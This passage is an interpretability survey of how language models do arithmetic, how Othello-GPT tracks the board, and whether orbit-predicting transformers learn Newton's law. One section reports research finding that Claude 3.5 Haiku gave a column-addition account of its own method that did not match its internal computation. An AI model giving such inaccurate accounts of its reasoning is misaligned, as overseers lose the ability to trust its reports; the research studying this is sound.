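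The pair recorded GPT-J's vectors for the numbers from 0 to 360 and used a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, to look for repetition. They found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. These periods suit decimal numbers, since last digits repeat every ten numbers and even numbers every two. For numbers below 100, the vectors also changed steadily with the number's size. The pair combined these patterns in one formula and added a wave with a period of 100:

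vector for a ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a fitted table of weights. With one period, this formula describes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Each step from one number to the next moves a point around a circle and a little way along a straight line. With four periods, there are four circles and one shared line.

On the circle with period 10, 36 lies six tenths of the way round, at 216 degrees, and 59 lies at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, equivalent to 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees. They add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. This is the Clock method from the small networks, with several periods suited to decimal numbers.

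To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J one sum and patched in the first number from another. In place of that number's real vector, they inserted an approximation and measured how much the logit of the other sum's answer rose. The figures are for the layer where each version worked best:

| What the researchers inserted | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| The real vector | 8.34 |
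| The helix | 7.21 |
| A general statistical summary of the same size | 6.13 |
| A polynomial of the same size | 3.09 |

The helix therefore preserves most of the information that GPT-J uses to add. A helix fitted to the same numbers in random order had no such effect, which makes it unlikely that the formula was flexible enough to fit anything. On some other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the statistical summary, so the vectors probably contain other structure that matters for those tasks.

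In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. When the two researchers replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with sums of waves, the model kept about 75 percent of the performance it had with their real inputs.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that turns two helices into one. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities for adding angles, but researchers still dispute the same middle step in much smaller networks. The helix for the sum also explained less of the model's behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the Clock may be only one of several methods that a model combines.

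Du's team found independent evidence that last digits lie on a circle. They tried to change the last digit of Llama 3 8B's answers by switching off the 50 neurons most important for the original digit and setting the 50 most important for another digit to their typical activity for that digit. This worked in 81 percent of cases overall. For answers that should have ended in 0, the success rates were:

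| New last digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 98.6 | 95.2 | 89.1 | 29.9 | 37.4 | 47.5 | 87.1 | 85.6 | 93.4 |

On a circle of ten digits, 9 is next to 0, whereas on a line it would be the farthest away. The digits opposite 0 on the circle are 4, 5 and 6, which were the hardest to reach. Du and colleagues suggest a link to the helix but did not test it. Distance cannot be the only factor, since 4 was the hardest target on average whatever the original digit.

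### Two paths for 36 + 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, and another works out its last digit.

The rough path puts the sum near 92. On the other path, a feature that responds to last digits of 6 and 9 favours numbers that end in 5. If the rough path narrowed the answer to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 would fit both paths. So the model can get the right tens digit without a separate step to carry the 1.

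The company's researchers tested this account by interfering with the paths. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. The two paths are therefore at least partly separate, but the account does not predict the effect of every intervention.

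When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That is column addition, and the researchers found no sign of it in the computation. They also traced the conversation in which they had asked for the sum in ordinary words, and found the same features active as when the prompt contained only the sum.

Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from training. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but it has to learn mental arithmetic without such examples. It can predict both kinds of text accurately even if its explanation doesn't match its computation. A model's description of its own method is therefore weak evidence of how it reached an answer. When a model writes out column addition before it answers, however, the digits it has written become part of its input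 and can influence the result.

### One addition module for sums, months and hours

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months in a ring, so one might have expected it to move round a circle of 12, much as the small networks do modular addition.

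To find where the addition happens, the team looked for the part of the model's activity that carries the starting month. Swapping this part between two questions just before the MLP in layer 18 changed the answer as expected almost every time. Just after that MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, and information about the answer had appeared. They found a similar change at the same layer for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

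The researchers then patched results from one task into another. When they inserted the result of 6 + 8 into questions about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, not 2. Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March but produced different numbers after patching.

The same method revealed the source of some mistakes. Llama often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October". Patching recovered the correct total (30 in this example) for 63 percent of the month questions that Llama answered incorrectly. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into the right month.

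The team identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that perform most of this computation, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent. When the researchers instead switched off all the other neurons in that MLP, accuracy fell only to 86 percent. Both tests left the other layers intact, so the 28 neurons are a crucial part of the circuit but not all of it. Almost all the neurons needed for sums involving months, weekdays and hours were among the same 28.

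The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group adds the two numbers on its own circle. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account from Goodfire, the interpretability company where some of the team work, explains the process with remainders. For 6 + 8, the circle with period 2 gives 0 + 0 = 0, the one with period 5 gives 1 + 3 = 4, and the one with period 10 gives 6 + 8 = 14, which is the same position as 4.

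As in the small networks, several circles separate candidates that one circle would confuse. If each circle scores a candidate by the cosine of its angle from the true sum, and all six count equally, the scores for 6 + 8 are:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Period 50 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
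| 13 or 15 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| 4 or 24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 3.12 |
| 34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 3.50 |
| 114 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |

The largest circle barely distinguishes 14 from 13 and 15, but the smallest one separates them clearly. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours.

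The calculation also shows that these circles cannot distinguish 14 from 114, because every period divides 100 exactly. The researchers saw the same confusion when they patched a total of 14 from a month question into an ordinary sum, which also raised the probability of 114. They suggest that questions about months never require the model to represent hundreds.

The study also suggests how a model might combine two circles. Each neuron in Llama's MLP layers multiplies two separate readings of its input. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends mainly on one number and a second that depends mainly on the other. The identities for adding angles require products of this kind. In ordinary sums, however, both readings depend on both numbers, and the researchers present their explanation of the multiplication as a hypothesis.

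The team tested the circles themselves by moving the model's activity on them to the position of a different sum. This changed the answer as intended, but only when they made the circles ten times their natural size. Such extreme activity may not show how the model normally works, and the need for it suggests that later layers also use information from elsewhere. In a footnote, Goodfire calls its story "compelling, but incomplete". The patching experiments are stronger evidence, because they used activity from real questions at its normal strength. The detailed findings still come from only one model, and the team did not study how the model turns 14 into February.

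### Symbols, word problems and code

A model may solve a problem in one form and fail when the same numbers appear in another. Llama 3 8B answered multiplication problems correctly 97 percent of the time when they were written as Python code, 75 percent when written in symbols and 65 percent when written as word problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) investigated whether the model uses different circuits for the three forms.

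They ranked the most important neurons for each form in three Llama models. The overlap was greatest when they considered only the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. In the later MLP layers, keeping only the shared neurons preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction, as long as there were enough of them. Removing the shared neurons hurt performance far more than removing the same number of random neurons.

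The researchers also looked for calculations that a model got right in one form and wrong in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of failures in addition and subtraction. For multiplication, it corrected 80 to 85 percent, while copying random neurons corrected almost none.

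Naganna's team concludes that the failures come mainly from different activity in a shared circuit. Their evidence is strongest for the last stage of the computation. By the later layers, the activity from a successful attempt already carries information about the correct answer, so copying it into a failed attempt could repair the output whatever caused the failure. For example, the model might have failed several layers earlier to extract the right numbers from a word problem.

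The rules that describe these neurons were less consistent than the neurons themselves. When the researchers applied Nikankin's matching method to the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B, it labelled 594 of the 784 neurons for addition. Only 53.9 percent kept exactly the same types of rule in all three forms, and the average across the four operations was 30.6 percent. These figures are well above chance, and partial agreement was higher. But if the best description of a neuron often changes with the wording of the question, it probably does more than follow one fixed rule.

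### Do the accounts conflict?

The accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to every result ending in 8 does so once every ten numbers, so it fits both a rule about digits and a wave with period 10. Likewise, a rule for even numbers corresponds to a wave with period 2, and a rule for a broad range of numbers can resemble part of a much longer wave. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves but regard them as only part of the mechanism.

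Some rules, such as those for equal inputs and for remainders after division by 7, are harder to express as these waves. Haiku also has features for results that begin with certain digits, and such results do not recur at regular intervals. The evidence for the helix is much stronger for addition than for multiplication or division, where the bag of heuristics remains the more complete explanation.

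The main uncertainty about addition is where the model combines the two numbers. A neuron can respond to "the result is between 150 and 180" only if it, or something before it, has combined the inputs. Nikankin's labels show when a neuron responds, but not whether it combined the inputs itself or received them already combined. Naganna and colleagues found that, for ordinary sums in Llama 3 8B, about four fifths of the labels describe the result rather than the inputs.

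The neurons' positions suggest that many of them respond to a sum the model has already computed. In GPT-J, Nikankin's team studied neurons from layer 17 onwards, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the model has mostly computed the sum by the end of layer 18. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition module is also in layer 18. If later neurons use that module's output, the model may add with a compact algorithm and then use many overlapping rules to select the right token. An algorithm whose parts run in parallel can look like a bag of heuristics when researchers examine one neuron at a time.

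Researchers could test this by patching the result of 70 + 90 into layer 18 while Llama processes 26 + 17, using activity at its natural strength and leaving the information about 26 and 17 in place. They would then observe the later neurons whose labels describe the result. If neurons for results between 150 and 180 became active and those for results in the forties became inactive, the later rules would depend on the module's sum. If the neurons still responded as they do to 26 + 17, they would be combining the inputs independently, as a bag of heuristics implies.

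The outcome would also help researchers predict mistakes. If the later neurons depend on the module, an imprecise sum should cause many of them to err in the same way, and wrong answers should often be close to the right one or differ from it by 100. If the neurons work independently, errors should depend more on which rules respond to a particular pair of numbers.

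## Othello-GPT: a board position computed from local rules

Researchers who study Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, also disagree about whether many narrow rules can amount to an algorithm. One move in Othello can change the colour of many pieces, so the network has to track more than a model adding two numbers does. But the rules are exact, so researchers can work out the right answer for any position and compare it with the network's activity.

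### The game and the network

Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. In work on this network, letters label the rows and numbers label the columns, so B4 lies directly below A4. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who cannot trap anything misses a turn.

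Othello starts with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens at C4, the white disc on D4 lies between two black ones and turns black. White then has three legal replies: C3, C5 and E3. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) divides the game into a rule that updates the board after each move and a constraint on which moves are legal. A network that is given only the moves must learn some substitute for both.

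In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network has eight layers and about 25 million weights. Each move is one of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four central ones, which are always occupied. The researchers did not give the network the rules or the board, and nothing in the input showed that B4 is next to A4.

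On new games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained copy. To test whether it had memorised games, the team trained another copy without any game that opens at C4, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was only 0.02 percent. A copy trained on about 112,000 games from human championships had an error rate of 5.17 percent.

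### The "mine or yours" encoding

Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, misclassified more than 20 percent of squares. Probes with an extra layer of neurons misclassified only 1.7 percent when applied to the network layer that gave the best results.

The team then tested whether the network used this information. They adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed, then let the computation continue. They counted as errors any legal moves on the new board that the network missed and any illegal moves it predicted. They ran two sets of 1,000 cases, one using boards that no legal game can reach. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.23 to 0.22 in one set and from 1.76 to 0.18 in the other. Because the edits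 also worked on unreachable boards, it is unlikely that they merely switched the network from one familiar game to another.

A simpler description came from Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network does not record discs as black or white. It records whether they belong to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes worked better than the more complex probes had worked with colours. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe read correctly, with the network's layers numbered from 0 to 7:

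| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, linear | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Colours, with an extra layer | 88.6 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Mine or yours, linear | 94.8 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

The linear probes failed on colours because a disc's colour is the product of two numbers, which a linear probe can add but not multiply. The first number is +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". The second is +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Their product is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one.

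The new encoding also made editing easier. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. Average errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. The network therefore has a world model in the limited sense that an internal record of the board affects its moves. Other researchers have tested whether it would use that record in a new task.

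### A rule about squares A4, B4 and C4

In 2024 Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager investigated how the network works out the board position. They traced one rule closely in their project note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*. If a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network shifts its record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

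The rule is a reasonable guess. D4 is a central square, so it is never empty. If B4 and C4 are also occupied, an unbroken line of discs runs down from A4, and the move may well have trapped some of them. Any trapped disc now belongs to the player who just moved, the opponent of the player about to move.

Neuron 421 in layer 1 carries out the rule. A neuron in layer 0 detects the move at A4 and pushes neuron 421 towards firing. Another layer 0 neuron, number 377, suppresses neuron 421 if nobody has played B4 yet. Three attention heads pass neuron 377 the information about whether B4 has been played. When neuron 421 fires, its output weights push all three squares towards "yours".

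The guess fails when the move at A4 traps discs along the row or a diagonal but not along the column. Lin's team looked at 50 games and found 13 in which B4 or C4 did not end up as "yours". In six of these, one of the two squares was empty and neuron 421 correctly did not fire. In the other seven, at least one of the discs was "mine" and the neuron fired anyway. Later computation corrected all seven mistakes, by layer 1 in one game, layer 3 in four and layer 4 in two.

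Even where the rule is right, it accounts for only part of the network's shift towards "yours" for C4, 20 to 25 percent in the first case the team examined. It also applies only to this part of the board, and the network uses other neurons for similar lines elsewhere.

The researchers found that the network's record of many squares swings back and forth across layers 0 to 4, as would be expected if many unreliable rules were contributing to it. Their best guess was that the network computes the board with a bag of independent heuristics, although they could not rule out that it had also learned a short algorithm. They traced one rule, which is weak evidence about how the network computes all 64 squares. Their evidence on the second half of the task, choosing legal moves, covers much more of the network.

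### The patterns that make a move legal

A move is legal if at least one line from its square contains one or more of the opponent's discs followed by one of the player's own. Lin's team called each such arrangement a board pattern. From the corner A1, a line can run in three directions and trap one to six discs, which gives 18 patterns. The whole board has 1,036 patterns.

The team found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns making one particular move legal. Each had an F1 score above 0.99 across 60,000 positions, which means it rarely fired without one of its patterns and rarely missed one. In layers 4 to 6, such neurons covered 75.2 percent of all patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6 percent when the team lowered the threshold to 0.9 and included neurons that serve more than one move. The true coverage may be slightly higher, because the total of 1,036 patterns appears to include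 76 for the four central squares, where nobody can move.

Switching off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and barely affected other squares. In a position with ten legal moves, each should get about 10 percent, so the move usually remains likely without the neuron. Switching off a pattern neuron in layer 7, the last layer, raised the probability of its move by an average of 15 points. Lin's team suspects that this layer lowers the probability of moves that earlier layers have made too likely, because training on random games favours giving every legal move the same probability.

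Some neurons respond mainly to the move number, regardless of the moves played. The move number helps predict legal moves because nobody can reach a corner in the first few moves, whereas corners and edges are more often legal late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found another sign of shortcuts. From about move 30, the network sometimes identifies all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its record of the board becomes fully correct, and this happens more often as the board fills. They suggest that simpler circuits may be enough by then, since an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Editing the record still changed the network's predictions in late positions, so it seems to use both the record and the shortcuts.

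### How many neurons follow short rules?

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the position, such as whether C3 is "yours" or whether the last move flipped D4. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

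The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the team replaced the well-described neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed those neurons instead. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute to the task.

In a finer test of individual patterns, Singh and colleagues chose, for each playable square, two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one on a diagonal and one in a row. They then switched off the neurons whose trees matched the first pattern. Outside the central four-by-four area, the move lost more than nine tenths of its probability in 34 percent of positions with the first pattern, and in 8 percent of positions with the second. The trees had evidently picked out the right neurons. But in about two thirds of the positions with the first pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and the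 team concluded that they were missing other mechanisms.

More than half of the neurons in layer 5 did not meet the 70 percent threshold. Some may follow rules that need more than four questions, and others may contribute to a computation spread over many neurons. According to Singh and colleagues, Jim Maar's 2025 post *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones across the whole board. These circuits do not follow the kind of rules the trees could find.

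Lin's team pointed out that a simple Othello program would never choose an illegal move. They suggested that the network's 0.01 percent error rate might come from rare positions that its heuristics handle badly, but left that question for later work.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used a more sensitive measure, the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves. This rises during the game and reaches 7.1 percent at move 58. The error rate of 0.01 percent counts only the network's top choices, so a program that picked moves at random according to the network's probabilities would make illegal moves far more often than that rate suggests.

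Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves from the network's activity without training a detector on labelled examples. They measured how far the activations shifted from one move to the next, and compared the moves just before a given point with those just after it. Given one illegal and one legal move, this method ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68 percent of the time. Using features from a sparse autoencoder raised the figure to about 75 percent. Both results are better than the 50 percent expected by chance, but well short of reliable detection.

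### An algorithm run in parallel

The main objection to the bag-of-heuristics explanation is that a network running a short algorithm in parallel can look like a bag of heuristics. A program for finding legal moves might check each square, each of the eight directions and each possible line length in turn. If a machine did all these checks at once, someone inspecting its parts would see over a thousand separate pattern detectors, but not the short program that generates them.

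The same thing happens in addition. Column addition handles one carry at a time, whereas a parallel adder works out every carry directly. The thousands column receives a carry in any of these cases:

- The hundreds digits add up to 10 or more.
- The hundreds digits add up to 9 and the tens digits to 10 or more.
- The hundreds and tens digits each add up to 9, and the units digits to 10 or more.

For 358 + 647, only the third condition holds, and the answer is 1,005. All such conditions follow from one general rule that works for numbers of any length. A column receives a carry if some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to 9. Taken alone, the third condition looks as arbitrary as the rule about A4.

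Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), a post on a computational complexity blog, describes a circuit as fixed hardware, with gates wired together to compute a function. Each circuit accepts inputs of one size, so a general method for adding needs a family of circuits, one for each length of number. A family is uniform if a single program can produce all its circuits. In a non-uniform family, the circuits for five-digit and six-digit numbers might have nothing in common. On this view, an algorithm for a parallel machine is a finite description of the circuits for every input size. The post concludes that non-uniformity plays a much larger role in AI than its author had believed.

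Othello-GPT handles only one size of board, so the strict definition does not apply to it. The nearest equivalent test is whether its rules can be described much more briefly than by listing them all. The rules for the pattern neurons may pass this test, since three nested loops generate all 1,036 patterns. An exact parallel algorithm would need detectors much like the ones Lin's team found.

The rule about A4 fits the objection less well, because it is sometimes wrong even when neuron 421 works as intended. But a parallel circuit can also contain steps that later steps cancel, and with only eight layers, the network may have to work this way. A person follows a game by updating the board after every move, which takes up to 60 consecutive steps. Othello-GPT can carry information from earlier moves to later ones only through its eight attention layers. Suppose the board after move 30 is complete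 at the end of layer 5. When the network processes move 31, it can use that result only from layer 6 onwards, by which point the new board should already be complete. In the earlier layers, it has to work with unfinished versions of past boards. One reasonable way to do that is to apply rules that are usually right and correct the errors later.

Research has found that the network's record of the board is more structured than a list of separate facts. Each of the 64 squares has three possible states, and linear probes use a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built all these directions from one vector for each square, one for each state and a shared rule for combining them. Their probe was as accurate as the linear ones, at 99 percent, with 57.5 percent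 as many adjustable numbers. Using it to edit the network's record of the board also worked.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained new networks of the same design on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant of Othello, a move removes the trapped discs instead of flipping them. The researchers could edit the network's board in this variant almost as well with a probe trained on the standard game as with one trained on the variant. In another experiment, the second game was ordinary Othello with its move tokens shuffled. The network represented the two boards in almost the same way, apart from a rotation. The networks therefore used a single format for the board under several sets of rules.

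Both papers are about how the network stores the board, but they do not show that the rules for computing it have a short description. Othello's symmetry offers a way to test whether they do. The starting position looks the same when reflected across either long diagonal or rotated 180 degrees, so the rule about A4 has exact counterparts for moves at D1, E8 and H5. For D1, the squares to check would be D2 and D3. If the network has a matching neuron with similar connections for each counterpart, one description could cover all four rules. If it uses different combinations of heuristics for the four moves, symmetry does not shorten the list of rules, and "bag of heuristics" would be the better name.

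### Is a bag of heuristics all there is?

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the idea to neural networks in general. Its author presents it as speculation and defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from the training data. Each layer contains many of them, and later layers use their outputs. A network generalises when it combines them in ways that did not occur in training. If this is right, researchers could explain a particular output by finding the heuristics behind it, without first cataloguing all the network's features.

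The rules that language models use for arithmetic fit this picture, as do Othello-GPT's pattern neurons. But almost anything else fits it too, because a single neuron already computes a simple function, so every network is a collection of simple functions by construction. This doesn't mean that people could understand the whole. A processor made of billions of logic gates is hard to understand, even though each gate is easy. The author accepts that a large enough bag could reproduce any behaviour, and defends only the narrower claim that people will be able to understand the pieces.

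One critic proposed limits that would make the hypothesis testable. For example, each heuristic might depend on fewer than five earlier ones, or make sense without reference to more than four others in the same layer. The author preferred to gather more evidence before committing to a limit. The decision trees for Othello-GPT are already limited to four questions each. With that limit and a threshold of 70 percent of the variation explained, short rules describe about 45 percent of the neurons in layer 5.

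## Correct outputs without the expected structure: planetary orbits and a skull image

Othello-GPT keeps a record of the board and uses it to predict legal moves, but it might not use that record to learn something else about the game, such as which player has more discs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this and applied it to networks trained on Othello games, walks along a line and planetary orbits. The networks predicted their training data almost perfectly, but most did poorly on the test.

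Another group found that two networks that draw the same picture of a skull build it in very different ways. Both experiments challenge the assumption that a network with correct outputs must have a good internal structure. Follow-up work suggests that the structure depends heavily on how researchers set up the training.

### The inductive bias probe

An enormous number of rules can fit the same hundred labelled examples, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of those rules rather than others. An Othello player who saw a hundred games, each labelled 0 or 1, might assume that the label depends on the final board and not on the order of the moves. A network with a world model of Othello should show the same tendency.

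The inductive bias probe measures this tendency. For a world model with a limited number of states, it works as follows:

1. The researchers decide which state each input leads to. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board.
2. They give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and draw 100 labelled examples.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples, which means training it a little further on the new task.
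4. They record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have 100 copies, each fine-tuned on a different dataset.
6. They compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the copies.

Because the labels are random, there is no correct label for a state outside the 100 examples. But each copy should give the same label to two inputs that lead to the same state, and should often give different labels to two that lead to different states. Vafa and colleagues score each property from 0, for an uninformative network, to 1. They need both scores because a network that gave every input the same label would score perfectly on the first property but fail on the second.

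The simplest test was a walk along a line of two to five positions. The walk starts at position 1, and each token is a step right, a step left or a pause. "Right, right, left" and "right, pause" both end at position 2. The position is always one plus the number of steps right minus the number of steps left, so a network could find it by counting steps.

The team compared transformers with other designs, including the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a running memory. After pretraining, all the networks predicted valid steps on the five-position line every time, and their top choices in Othello were legal more than 99 percent of the time. Their probe scores were much lower:

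| Network | Line, same state | Line, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, random weights | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The pretrained LSTM did fairly well on the line task, but the pretrained transformer did not. In Othello, the pretrained transformer scored no better than one with random weights on the first measure and worse on the second.

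Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping states by which moves are legal next. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line allow the same steps, and many different Othello boards allow the same moves. Pretrained networks were worse at distinguishing such states. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing states with the same legal moves, compared with 0.63 for states whose legal moves differed. A network fine-tuned to output the whole board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

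These results are compatible with the evidence that Othello-GPT uses its record of the board to predict legal moves, the task it learned in training. The probe instead tests whether a network relies on the board when it learns a new task from a few examples. The Othello scores come only from openings of up to ten moves, so they may not hold for later positions.

### Accurate orbits and a missing law of gravity

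In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. His geometry predicted their positions very well but did not explain why they move that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applies to falling objects and tides. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn this law.

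The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token.

The network predicted orbits in new solar systems very accurately. Its average squared error when predicting 100 steps ahead was about a thousand times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed each planet stayed in place.

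For the inductive bias probe, the state consisted of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The labels were now numbers computed from the state with simple formulas. The researchers compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

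The team then looked for Newton's law in the network. Under that law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the network on about 9,000 solar systems to predict the strength of this force. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so a network cannot easily infer the mass from the planet's positions. The team therefore gave the network the true force at two moments of each test orbit, so it only had to work out the effect of distance.

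Finally, they applied symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, to five samples of the network's predictions:

| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when it was run on the oracle's predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample and relies on task-specific heuristics.

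There is strong evidence that the network's predictions do not follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that they follow several separate laws. According to the paper's appendix, all five samples came from one fine-tuned network. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if no short formula fits well, the best-fitting one can easily change from sample to sample.

A network trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses also failed the probe. The team also gave positions from an orbit and ten true values of the force to three commercial language models from 2025, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other moments were poor, even though their training text contains a great deal of physics.

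Fine-tuning also changes the network that researchers are trying to examine. The 2026 paper *The Observer Effect in World Models* raises this concern in its subtitle, "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics".

### Changing the set-up: Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training with its own random vector, so the network has to learn from data how the bins are arranged in space, even that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. They examined the trained network that Vafa's team had released and found only a rough map of space. A linear probe explained 86 percent of the variation in the coordinates, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network that cannot locate a planet precisely cannot compute its distance from the sun, which it needs to compute the force.

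In a simpler task with small transformers, the team measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

unexplained variation ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins reduces the data needed but makes positions less precise.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's team had tried this too but found it worked less well. This may be because small errors accumulate when a network feeds its own predictions back in as input, until the simulated planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu's team added random noise to the positions during training so the network learned to continue an orbit from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, this version made better predictions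 than the one with bins at every dataset size they tested.

The network still did not represent forces precisely. That happened only after the researchers reduced the number of past positions it could see from 100 to two. In Newtonian mechanics, two recent positions are enough to predict the next one if the time step Δt is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

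For example, suppose a planet moves round a sun at (0, 0) in a circle of radius 1, in units where the acceleration at that distance is also 1. With a time step of 0.2, it moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull moves it by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimal places.

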